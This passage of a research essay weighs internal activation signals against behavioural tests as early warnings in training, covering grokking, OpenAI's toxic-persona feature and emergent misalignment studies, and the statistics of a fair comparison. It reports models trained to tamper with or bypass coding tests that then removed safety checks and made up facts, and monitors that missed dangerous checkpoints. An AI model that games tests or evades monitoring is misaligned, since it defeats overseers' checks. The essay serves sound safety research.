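| Most likely answer is the right one | 5,000 | 549 |
| Probability of the right answer reaches 0.1 | 4,451 | 0 |
| Loss falls 10% below its starting value | 500 | −3,951 |

The true lead is zero in every row. Requiring all ten symbols gives an apparent lead of almost 900 steps. The loss starts at 20 and falls by 1 every 250 steps, so using it as the measure gives an apparent lag of nearly 4,000 steps. A loss alarm this sensitive would also fire in many negative runs.

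A critic can hide a real lead without such an extreme rule. If the critic tries ten behavioural measures with the same random error as the probes in the earlier example and uses the earliest, that measure will appear about 310 steps too early on average, enough to hide a true lead of 300 steps.

### Schaeffer and the dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about this problem in connection with model size. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, with scores near chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of measure. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which recounts the argument, accuracy and exact match jumped sharply where the loss and the probability of each token improved smoothly and predictably.

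*From Approximation to Emergence* writes the mechanism as

A = P(Z > τ),

where Z is the model's underlying score on a question, τ is the pass mark and A is the share of questions passed. If Z is about the same for every question, A shoots up as Z passes the mark. If questions differ a lot in difficulty, A rises gradually, because the model passes them one after another. The same steady improvement can therefore look sudden on one test and gradual on another.

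Some jumps remain even with a smoother measure. Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), using saved checkpoints and two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. They tracked accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options and averaged over questions. All three began to improve only when the model's loss on its general training text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

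A smooth measure therefore does not necessarily give an early signal. Test loss in modular addition is continuous, yet it stayed flat for thousands of steps while the new mechanism formed. Schaeffer's argument also does not rule out accuracy as a measure of the event. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that how to interpret a measure depends on what counts as mastering the task, as well as on the measure's mathematical form. If only fully correct answers are useful, exact match can define the event to be predicted, while a finer behavioural measure serves as the rival to the internal signal.

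### Frequencies read from the finished network

The best-known internal lead, in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, depends on a different kind of hindsight. Restricted loss and excluded loss are both calculated using the five frequencies found in the finished network, which someone watching the run live would not have known. There were 56 possible frequencies, so even a researcher who knew the network would use five would have had 3.8 million sets to choose from.

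The two measures also may not be internal, because both are computed from the network's output scores. For each possible answer, Nanda and colleagues treated the scores on the 12,769 sums as a pattern over the table of sums and decomposed it into waves. Restricted loss keeps only the constant term and the 20 wave components of the five frequencies, and excluded loss removes those frequencies.

Both filters act on the outputs, so anyone who had the output probabilities for every sum could calculate the two losses without looking inside the network. Even the five frequencies can be identified from the output scores once training has finished, because their 20 components stand out. Restricted and excluded loss are therefore behavioural signals by the definition used here, although Nanda and colleagues found them by studying the network's internals.

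In another test, Nanda and colleagues altered the activations in the middle of the network, keeping only the ten directions that carry the five frequencies, and then measured the loss. The result is an ordinary loss, but it counts as an internal signal because calculating it requires access to the activations. In borderline cases, a measure is behavioural if someone who can only submit inputs and read output probabilities could calculate it.

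Access to the inside and knowledge of the finished network are separate advantages, as the measures from this one experiment show.

| Measure | Needs access to the inside | Needs the finished network | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test loss | No | No | Fell from about epoch 9,400 |
| Restricted loss | No | Yes | Began to fall between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 |
| Excluded loss | No | Yes | Rose between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 |
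| Concentration of the weights on a few frequencies | Yes | No | Rose sharply from about epoch 9,400 |
| Sum of squared weights | Yes | No | Fell from about epoch 1,400, and faster from epoch 9,400 |

The concentration measure is internal and needs no hindsight, but it gave no lead time. The sum of squared weights changed early, but weight decay can also shrink the weights of networks that never grok.

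The well-known lead of thousands of steps is therefore between two behavioural measures, and the earlier one needed information from the end of the run. A researcher could remove this hindsight by picking the strongest frequencies at each checkpoint from that checkpoint alone. Some of the early picks would probably be wrong, which would shorten the lead.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made the most prominent claim that an internal signal can reveal misalignment before behaviour does. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight subjects, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

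The behavioural measure was a misalignment score based on 44 prompts. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for evil intent, and the score was the share of answers graded 4 or 5. The researchers sampled another answer whenever one was off-topic, garbled, satirical or a refusal.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues do not say how many answers they sampled per prompt, but their results suggest 25. In one test, a single borderline answer made up 0.1% of the total, which after rounding implies between about 670 and 2,000 answers. They also report that 28% of the answers to one question and 8% of the answers to another were misaligned, which fits 25 answers per prompt (7 and 2 misaligned), or 1,100 per model. A score of zero would then rule out rates above about 0.3%, if the answers were independent.

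The score is coarse mainly because a model whose typical grade rises from 1 to 3 still scores zero. Resampling satirical answers also removes behaviour that may be relevant, since several of the features most strongly linked to misalignment concern sarcasm.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found those features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features and used 64 for each token. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

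Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activation on the evaluation prompts rose in the misaligned models. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the original model's activations and checking whether its answers became misaligned. They then adjusted the strength of the added direction for the 40 most effective features and kept ten.

The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was tenth in the original ranking. It is called the toxic persona feature because it responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

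The toxic persona feature was also chosen with hindsight, because selecting it required finished misaligned models and prompts already known to expose them. To see how much this mattered, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the training data. This feature came 58th and three sarcasm features also made the top 100, but two of the final ten fell outside the top 1,000. Someone unaware of the misalignment could therefore have had this feature on a list of 100, but would still have had to work out which features mattered.

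A follow-up study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, searched the 1,000 features that had fallen most. The feature that fell furthest is linked to the model's usual manner as an assistant, and restoring it brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%. This feature would be a simpler choice for future monitoring because it ranks first before any features are tested individually, though the ranking still requires misaligned models for comparison.

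### The rise at 5% bad data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues next mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. For both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active when as little as 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero with 25% bad data for health and 75% for code.

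These results show a lead in terms of the share of bad data, not training time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the comparison uses those models after training. A run with 25% bad data never passes through the state of the 5% model, because a quarter of its examples are bad from the start. The 20-percentage-point gap for health therefore cannot be converted into training steps. Measuring lead time would require tracking both signals through a single run.

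It is also unclear whether the rise at 5% was an early warning. The 5% model finished training with a score of zero, so as far as the 44 prompts can measure, it never became misaligned. An alarm at 5% is therefore false if the aim is to predict the score of the model in training, but correct and useful if the aim is to find out whether a dataset contains material that would cause trouble in larger amounts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mostly make the second kind of claim, proposing the feature as a way to audit training data and to predict whether a training procedure leads to misalignment.

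An exploratory study on the forum LessWrong, *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, found a similar gap in two small Llama models trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The internal signal was how far the activations had turned away from those of a model trained only on good advice. They had already turned 28% as far with 5% bad data, and 45% as far with 10%, as in the model trained only on bad advice. Judges flagged a meaningful share of answers to 400 open-ended questions only when all of the training data was bad.

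In the study, an AI agent then searched for a better behavioural test by repeatedly rewriting the prompts to make misalignment show up at lower shares of bad data. A prompt succeeded at a given share if two judges each scored the answer at least 10 points below the answer from the model trained on good advice. Closed questions with high stakes worked well, as did wording that gave the model permission to relax its standards. The best prompts revealed misalignment at 50% bad data instead of 100%, which is still far above 5%.

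This is one of the few direct attempts to test whether a better behavioural measure would close such a gap, and the result favours the internal signal. The search had the benefit of hindsight, since the agent could see which prompts worked on the models under study. But it varied only the prompts and kept a fairly demanding threshold of 10 points, while the activations had no threshold to meet. Two models trained on different examples will always differ a little, and Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless training can also move activations substantially. To interpret the 28%, we would need to know how far apart two models trained only on good advice can be.

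### What the wider evaluation found

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also applied a larger evaluation to the mixtures of secure and insecure code, using 179 prompts that covered more kinds of bad behaviour. Most of its measures followed the same trend as the 44-prompt score, but the tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its normal level first. The researchers conclude that narrow misalignment may emerge slightly before broad misalignment.

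A behavioural measure therefore moved earlier than the main score, and it was an obvious one to try, because the bad examples teach the model to write vulnerable code. Replacing the main score with this measure would shorten the feature's lead but probably not remove it, since the main score needed 75% bad data and "slightly before" that is still far from 5%. The measure is also narrower, because a developer who sees it rise learns that the model has picked up a bad coding habit, but not that it may soon recommend robbing a bank.

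Adding measures can also produce false warnings. In the larger evaluation, some measures, such as hallucination, rose after any training, whether the examples were good or bad. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code. Without that correction, a critic could have cited hallucination as a behavioural measure that moved at 5% bad data, even though it would also have moved at 0%.

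### Models that cheat but score zero

The strongest evidence that the toxic persona feature can reveal something standard tests miss comes from models that learned to cheat. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that tampered with or bypassed the tests meant to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 prompts. The feature was still more active in it than in a model trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

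The model did behave badly in other ways. It more often gave confident answers that required tools it did not have, removed safety checks while pursuing another goal, and made up facts about events after its training. More samples from the 44 prompts might never have shown this, because those prompts test for other things. A rise in an internal feature that spans several kinds of bad behaviour could give a developer reason to look further. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o also increased two of these three behaviours, so the link is probably not a coincidence.

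The same experiment also supports the other side. Three behavioural tests detected the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues chose these tests because they suspected that cheating might lead to subtler misbehaviour, so they did not need the feature to decide what to test. They did not compare the feature with the three tests as training progressed, so we do not know which would have given the earlier warning.

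A developer who relies on the feature alone can also miss misalignment that the score detects. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on some sets of answers written by people, misalignment scores rose along with incoherence, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. They think this is a different effect, in which a confused model occasionally says something malicious.

### Hallucination before malice

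A behavioural signal can give early warning of other behaviour. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights on medical or mathematical answers in *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper. Each subject had normal, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of the answers, which made six training runs. Every two steps, GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice.

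In the medical runs with bad data, hallucination rose before malice. Park, Chauhan and Liu suggest that hallucination is the easier change because the model already tends to make things up, whereas training must undo the model's safety habits to produce malice. They report a lead of 18–22 checkpoints, which would be 36–44 steps. However, by their own onsets, hallucination began rising at step 2 and malice at steps 14–16, a gap of only 12–14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. The peaks do not explain the difference either, since hallucination peaked at checkpoints 10–30 and malice at checkpoints 15–40.

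In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores passed 60 but malice stayed close to zero. If malice was the event to predict, an alarm based on hallucination would have been false. The study had only one run per condition, so it cannot give a false alarm rate, but it shows that whether hallucination warns of malice depends on the subject.

In the medical result, hallucination had already risen at the first checkpoint after training began, so an internal signal measured on the same schedule could at best have tied with it. A researcher who compared a signal that tied with hallucination only against malice would have reported a lead of at least 12 steps.

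### Would some behavioural measure have moved as early?

Sceptics can answer any internal lead by saying that some behavioural measure would have moved just as early. To conclude from this that the internal signal had no advantage, they need four premises:

1. The internal change altered the model's outputs on at least some inputs.
2. Some number computed from the outputs registers that alteration.
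3. That number stands out from the noise as early as the internal signal does, with the same resources and false alarm rate.
4. Someone could have chosen that number before seeing the result.

An internal change may not affect outputs, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. But there is good evidence that the toxic persona feature does affect them. Adding it to the original GPT-4o changed the model's answers, raised the probability the model assigned to every bad-advice dataset, and lowered it for almost every good-advice dataset. Even a small rise in the feature should therefore shift the output probabilities a little.

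Any change in a model's outputs will show up in some function of those outputs. Restricted loss, for example, shows such a change long before ordinary test loss does. But the general premise is true almost by definition if we allow every possible function and input, so it adds very little to the argument.

Only an experiment can show whether the change stands out from the noise. For OpenAI's health mixtures, a good candidate would be the probability of a bad answer compared with that of a good one on a set of new health questions. The 5% mixture contained 300 bad answers, and training on them directly raises the probability of similar ones, so this measure might well have moved at 5%. The prompt search on the Llama models is evidence against this.

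The study by Nghiem and colleagues is better evidence, because they set their behavioural threshold of 6% using calibration runs before testing on three new datasets. Their monitor and the behavioural score usually crossed the threshold at the same checkpoint, which supports the sceptics' view, at least for that monitor. However, Nghiem and colleagues had trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers, so it was unlikely to fire before that rate rose. A monitor trained to predict later misalignment might do better.

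Choosing the measure in advance is often the hardest part. To compare good and bad health answers, a developer needs examples of the bad advice, but if they had found those in the training data, they could remove them. Computing restricted loss required the frequencies from the finished network. Testing for vulnerable code is much easier to think of, at least for a developer training a model to write code.

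Without the last two premises, the argument shows only that the outputs contained the information, not that anyone would have found it in time. Nobody can refute it either, because a sceptic whose measures all fail can always propose another. Supporters of internal signals can do the same when a feature fails to lead, since they have 2.1 million others to choose from.

The sceptics' argument becomes testable once they commit to particular measures. They could name the prompts, judge, number of samples and threshold, or agree on a search with a fixed budget. They would develop their alarm on the same runs as the team working on the internal signal, and both teams would freeze their choices before seeing new runs. The sceptics could then predict, for example, that their alarm will fire no more than 100 steps after the internal one at the same false alarm rate.

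For OpenAI's result, the equivalent prediction is that a named behavioural measure will be reliably higher in models trained with 5% bad data than in models trained with none. If it is not, the sceptics' claim is false for that measure and number of samples. They could still propose a better measure, but they would have to test it on another set of new models.

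## Designing and analysing a fair comparison

In the artificial language that Howe built to provoke false alarms, the rule that combined an internal and a behavioural sign fired a median of 1,900 steps before induction. An internal alarm based on the early rise of the induction score, which measures how strongly the network attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, fired about 550 steps before induction. Neither rule fired in ten blocked runs. These results do not show how much warning a purely behavioural alarm could give if its threshold were strict enough to avoid false alarms, which a fair comparison could settle.

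### The quantity to estimate

The experiment trains small two-layer transformers on this language. The event is induction by Howe's criterion of a 2-nat advantage on repeated sequences. One team builds an internal alarm and another builds a behavioural alarm. For each run in which the event happens, let I be the step at which the internal alarm fires, B the step at which the behavioural alarm fires and E the step of the event. The paired difference is

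d = min(B, E) − min(I, E).

Taking the minimum means that an alarm after the event counts as if it had fired at the event, since it gives no warning. The goal is to estimate the average of d over new training runs when both alarms have the same false alarm rate, here at most 5%, and the same compute at each checkpoint.

Both alarms must be computed from the same saved weights. Retraining the network from the same seed to log the second signal is not enough, because the second run may differ from the first. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that, for a network of about 12,000 weights, changing only the number of processor threads altered whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 same-seed comparisons, although the overall rate of grokking hardly changed.

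### What each team may tune

The teams first work on development runs, for example 20 ordinary runs and 30 blocked ones. They then freeze their alarm rules and publish them before anyone trains the test runs.

| Fixed for both teams from the start | Tuned by each team on the development runs |
|---|---|
| Event, training settings and run length | Measure, including any probe or grader |
| Checkpoint steps | Prompts |
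| Compute per checkpoint | Smoothing and number of consecutive readings |
| Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Threshold |
| Main analysis and smallest lead of interest | Any rule for combining several readings |

Each team gets the same number of candidate rules to try, say 200, and the same compute and working hours. This is needed because fresh test runs correct for rules that did well by luck during the search, but not for a behavioural alarm that nobody tried very hard to improve.

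*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) shows why the runs must be fresh. In training on GuanDan, a Chinese card game, one of two modified methods beat the baseline by 0.034 on the paper's performance measure over five seeds, so it advanced to a preregistered test. On five new seeds, it did worse than the baseline every time, by 0.056 on average.

Preregistration also has to define success. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, preregistered the first checkpoint with test accuracy above 95% as their outcome. Modified two-layer networks reached that threshold far sooner than ordinary ones, but 20 of 25 modified networks were still above 95% at the end of training, compared with 23 of 25 ordinary ones. They labelled the end-of-training comparison post hoc and recommended registering both outcomes in future.

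### How many runs

Let σ be the standard deviation of d between runs and δ the smallest average lead worth detecting. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of positive runs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² = 7.85 × (σ/δ)².

With σ = 400 steps and δ = 200 steps, this is 31.4, so the experiment needs 32 runs (34 with the usual correction for small samples). σ has to come from development runs. In Howe's difficult language, the lead of the combined alarm ranged from 1,525 to 2,100 steps in ten runs, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 190. The difference between two alarms includes the noise of both, so 400 is a cautious guess.

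Testing other signals would take far more runs. In Sivasankar's experiments, the gap between the internal onset and grokking had a standard deviation of 816 steps on the most regular task and 3,267 on the least regular. Detecting a 200-step lead would take about 131 runs on the first and nearly 2,100 on the second.

Measuring both alarms in every run saves a lot of training if slow runs delay both. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) retrained ten configurations with five seeds each and found that the grokking step typically varied by 8% of its average, and by 18% at most. For a change around step 6,000, 8% is 480 steps. If each alarm has a standard deviation of 480 steps and the two have a correlation of 0.65, the standard deviation of their difference is 480 × √(2 × 0.35), or about 400 steps. With separate runs for each alarm, the researcher would need 91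 runs per alarm.

The formula counts only runs in which the event happens. In one of Lin and Wang's tasks, 177 of 1,000 runs generalised, so a researcher would have to train about 180 runs to get 32 positive ones. Lin and Wang analysed only the 105 generalising runs whose accuracy curves met further conditions on shape. That suits a study of mechanism, but a test of an alarm should include all 177, because a user can't tell in advance which runs will meet those conditions.

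Counts from a few runs also give imprecise estimates of how often something happens. Truong and colleagues note that when an event occurs in ten runs out of ten, the 95% interval for its true rate still extends down to 69%.

The test also includes 59 blocked runs to check the false alarm rate. If an alarm never fires in them, that would bound its rate below 5%. The whole experiment takes 141 small runs. Howe trained 118 language models of this kind on a single consumer graphics card.

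### Runs in which an alarm never fires

Four invented test runs show how the paired difference treats missing alarms.

| Run | Event (step) | Internal alarm | Behavioural alarm | d (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 4,900 | 5,300 | +400 |
| 2 | 6,400 | Never | 5,800 | −600 |
| 3 | 5,800 | 5,000 | Never | +800 |
| 4 | 7,000 | Never | Never | 0 |

The average is 150 steps. If the researcher kept only runs in which both alarms fired, run 1 would remain and the lead would appear to be 400 steps.

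Medical statisticians call this kind of average a restricted mean. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as the average survival from time 0 to a chosen limit, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. For an alarm, the survival curve shows the share of runs in which it has not yet fired. The difference between two restricted means is the average time gained within the limit, an interpretation that *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives for patients.

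Hampton and colleagues applied the method to grokking, with a limit of 50,000 epochs. All 25 of their modified one-layer networks crossed 95%, at epoch 768 on average. Only 8 of the 25 ordinary networks did, at epoch 37,350 on average. Counting the other 17 at the 50,000-epoch limit gives the ordinary networks a restricted mean of 45,952 epochs, which is 45,184 more than the modified networks. Leaving out those 17, the slowest networks, would have shrunk the difference to about 36,600 epochs.

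The result depends on the limit. A longer limit would probably have increased the difference, since many of the 17 would have gone on failing for longer. If no run in a group crosses within the limit, the group's restricted mean equals the limit. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) warns that a ratio to such a group compares the other group with the length of the observation window, not with an observed time.

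When runs stop at different steps, for instance because some crash, the researcher can estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each step where an alarm fires, the method multiplies the curve by the share of runs still under observation in which the alarm did not fire. This assumes that the stopped runs would have behaved like the others. The event itself must not be counted as such a stop, because the method would then treat a missed event as if the alarm could still have given a warning later.

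To put an interval around the average, the researcher can resample runs with replacement and recalculate the average many times. Resampling whole runs keeps each run's two alarms together. Hampton and colleagues had five divisions of the data and five seeds, so they resampled both and obtained an interval of 39,480 to 49,128 epochs. Resampling needs a reasonable number of runs. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* notes that three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples.

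A sign test is a useful check because it doesn't need a time for an alarm that never went off. Sivasankar counted a reading as first if it crossed its threshold before the other did, or if the other never crossed. With 32 untied runs, one alarm has to come first in at least 23 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

### Noisy curves and the jackknife

A very noisy curve can cross its threshold by chance long before the real change. Brain recordings from single participants have this problem, and in 1998 Miller, Patterson and Ulrich proposed a jackknife method to solve it. The method leaves out one participant at a time, averages the curves of the rest, and measures the onset on each of these smoother averages.

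With n training runs, leaving out each run in turn gives n estimates of the lead between two signals, each based on n − 1 runs. The estimates resemble each other because they share nearly all their data, so an ordinary t-test would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Kiesel, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement of ERP latency differences*, correct for this by dividing the t value by n − 1. With 20 runs, a t value of 38 becomes 2.

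Smulders (2010), in *Simplifying jackknifing of ERPs and getting more out of it*, showed how to recover an onset for each participant. If j is the onset in the average that leaves out one run, and J is the mean of all n such onsets, then the onset for that run is

o = nJ − (n − 1)j.

Suppose 20 runs give J = 5,000, and leaving out run 7 gives 4,990. The recovered onset for run 7 is 20 × 5,000 − 19 × 4,990 = 5,190. The average became slightly earlier without run 7 because that run was late. We can use the recovered onsets in ordinary tests with no further correction.

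Smulders tested the method on simulated recordings of 12 participants whose true onsets averaged 400 milliseconds. Over 1,000 repetitions, reading each noisy curve separately gave an average of 261 milliseconds, and the jackknife gave 397. In a lead-time study, the early bias from separate readings would favour whichever signal was noisier.

How much jackknifing helps depends on the shape of the signal. For signals that rise steadily but at different speeds across participants, *Why jackknifing yields good latency estimates* (2009) found that the jackknife can have as little as 10–20% of the usual error variance. *Detecting the onset of the lateralized readiness potential* (Mordkoff and Gianaros, 2000) compared many techniques and recommended regression-based ones for most data of this type.

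Training runs can change at very different times, which can shift the onset measured from their average curve. If two copies of the imaginary run have midpoints at steps 4,000 and 6,000, their separate onsets at a threshold of 0.1 average 4,451. The average of their curves crosses 0.1 at step 3,653, about 800 steps earlier. The researcher should therefore use the jackknife only on runs with similar timing, or align the runs by the event first. Either way, the jackknife can support only a claim about the order in which the signals change, because someone monitoring a single run could not have used an alarm that depends on the average of many runs.

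### Tests with a known answer

Before using the test runs, the researchers should check their whole procedure on data where they know the right answer. The first check uses simulated runs with no lead. Both signals come from the same underlying curve, with noise matched to the development runs, and one of them is processed as the internal signal will be, including its logging schedule, smoothing and threshold search. Among 1,000 simulated experiments of 32 runs each, about 50 should show a significant lead by chance. A count outside roughly 36 to 64 means something in the procedure is biased.

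A version that uses real data has more realistic noise. The researchers randomly split the behavioural prompts into two halves, neither of which can truly lead the other, and treat one half as if it were the internal signal.

The second check adds a known lead to the data and tests whether the analysis recovers it. Kiesel and colleagues did this with real brain recordings by splitting trials at random into two groups and shifting one group by 7.8 milliseconds. They repeated the simulated experiment 1,000 times to see which methods recovered the shift. For training runs, researchers can shift one of the two halves 200 steps earlier. The average estimate should be close to 200 steps, and about 800 of the 1,000 experiments should detect the lead if σ really is 400.

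Both checks are necessary because a procedure can pass one and fail the other. A procedure with thresholds of 0.1 for the internal signal and 0.98 for behaviour reports a lead of 1,520 steps when there is none, and 1,720 steps when a lead of 200 is planted. It fails the first check but passes the second, because its estimate rises by the correct amount. A procedure that reports median leads from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart passes the first check but usually misses a lead of 200 steps.

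A known answer also helps to explain a failure. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, standard alarm methods caught few of the known declines in time. The paper also mistakenly computed one signal with extra information about how the images were made. With that version, the same methods flagged most declines on time with few false alarms. The methods could evidently detect a decline when a signal registered it clearly, which suggests that the failure came from the other signals.

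### A sensitivity table

The main result uses one false alarm rate, one budget and one checkpoint spacing, all fixed in advance. A sensitivity table shows how the lead changes with these settings. The table below is for the imaginary run when behaviour truly trails the internal signal by 200 steps. Each signal gets the same number of samples, the internal signal has a full effect of ten standard deviations, the grader makes no mistakes, and the run lasts 10,000 steps.

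| False alarms allowed | Checkpoint spacing (steps) | Lead with 100 samples | Lead with 1,000 samples | Lead with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of negative runs | 100 | 70 | −220 | −500 |
| 5% of negative runs | 1,000 | 110 | −180 | −460 |
| 20% of negative runs | 100 | 100 | −190 | −480 |
| 20% of negative runs | 1,000 | 150 | −140 | −430 |

The false alarm rate and the spacing each change the lead by about 50 steps at most. Wider spacing helps the internal alarm slightly because noise is less likely to cross the threshold when there are fewer checks. The sample budget matters much more. The internal alarm comes first with 100 samples, but the behavioural alarm comes first with 1,000.

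A researcher with these results could claim that the internal alarm gives earlier warning when a developer can collect only about 100 samples per checkpoint. A general claim that the internal alarm is earlier would be false, even though the internal change came first. The table should also report the grader's accuracy. If the grader caught 90% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, the lead at 10,000 samples in the first row would be about +250 steps instead of −500.

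If a lead holds in only some cells of a table, its description should say which ones. The researcher should not choose the most favourable cell as the main result after seeing the table, since that would be another search for the earliest alarm. *Effects of task variables on measures of the mean onset latency* (1996), a study of onset measures for brain recordings, recommends choosing the measure according to the hypothesis, so that conclusions rest on the more conservative test. A researcher who claims an internal lead should therefore rely on the reasonable settings that most favour the behavioural signal.

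### What each result would mean

With 32 runs and a standard deviation of 400 steps, the 95% interval extends about 144 steps either side of the average. Suppose the teams agreed in advance that leads shorter than 200 steps are too small to matter.

| Result on the test runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Average +350, interval 206 to 494 | The internal alarm gives usefully earlier warning under these conditions |
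| Average +170, interval 26 to 314 | The internal alarm is earlier, but perhaps not by a useful amount |
| Average +100, interval −44 to 244 | Undecided; more runs are needed |
| Average +20, interval −124 to 164 | A tie for practical purposes |
| Average −350, interval −494 to −206 | The behavioural alarm gives usefully earlier warning, although the internal change may still come first |
| Clearly different false alarm rates in the blocked test runs | No fair result yet; the thresholds need resetting and testing on new runs |

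Claiming a tie requires the whole interval to fall within 200 steps of zero. If the true lead is zero, the experiment needs about 42 runs for an 80% chance of this result, ten more than it needs to detect a lead.

The internal and behavioural signals effectively tie in Nghiem and colleagues' study, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. If their 24 dangerous runs are independent, the counts and range of leads they report imply a 95% interval of about −2.5 to +3.3 steps, which excludes an average lead or lag of 10 steps, the gap between checkpoints. The runs share models and datasets, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

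Their monitor is still useful for screening checkpoints because each reading takes little work. It requires no generated text, whereas the behavioural test generates 72 answers and uses another model to grade each one twice. The monitor flagged five safe checkpoints, all in runs that later became dangerous, and flagged none in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

The internal signal may also help only when combined with the behavioural signal, as in Howe's repaired rule. If each signal alone would fire in 20% of negative runs and these false alarms are independent, requiring both signals cuts the rate to 4%. The thresholds can then be lowered, which can allow an earlier alarm.

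To attribute this gain to the internal signal, the researcher has to compare the combination with a pair of behavioural signals that has the same total budget, because any second signal with different false alarms could help, including a behavioural one. If the best behavioural pair in Howe's difficult language also led by about 1,900 steps with no more false alarms, the internal signal would not have improved the warning.

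### A single large run

A developer who trains one very large model gets one value of d and cannot estimate how much it would vary between runs. A single run also gives no false alarm rate and can mislead about causes. Ootani's early single runs suggested that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking, but 100 paired runs showed no detectable effect on the overall rate.

A single run can test a forecast frozen in advance. In the earlier example of Howe's frozen rule, an alarm at step 5,000 gave a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. If the run lasts 20,000 steps and the alarm means nothing, so that the event is equally likely at any later step, the event would fall in this interval 8% of the time. If the forecast works as intended and is right 90% of the time, a hit is about 11 times as likely, so one hit is moderate evidence that the forecast works. A large model also acquires many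 abilities, and a developer could register a forecast for each. Several hits would be stronger evidence than one, but weaker than hits in the same number of separate runs, because one change in the speed of training could shift all the events together.

Measurements at one point in a single training run can also show which signal came first. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), an internal reading reached 93.25 when the model answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly. The reading was above 89.5, a boundary set beforehand to rule out confounding explanations, so the boundary couldn't have been chosen to fit the result. But the comparison still uses pass-or-fail accuracy, and it can't show how often the reading would cross the boundary in a model that never learned the task.

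Thresholds calibrated on smaller models may fail on larger ones. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, then applied it unchanged to two models with 14 billion. It caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints in one, Phi-4, and missed all 55 in the other, a Qwen model. After recalibration on the Qwen model's own training runs, it missed 9 of the 55. A developer with only one large run could not have known beforehand whether the original thresholds would work.

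Training from saved checkpoints can partly replace repeating the whole run. From a checkpoint shortly before the alarm, the developer can continue training several copies with the data in different orders and measure how much the gap between alarm and event varies. Another copy can continue without the data that teaches the ability. If the alarm fires in that copy too and the ability never appears, the alarm is false. This test uses a fraction of the compute of a full blocked run. Because the copies share all their training up to the split, they provide little evidence about how a model trained from a new starting point would behave.
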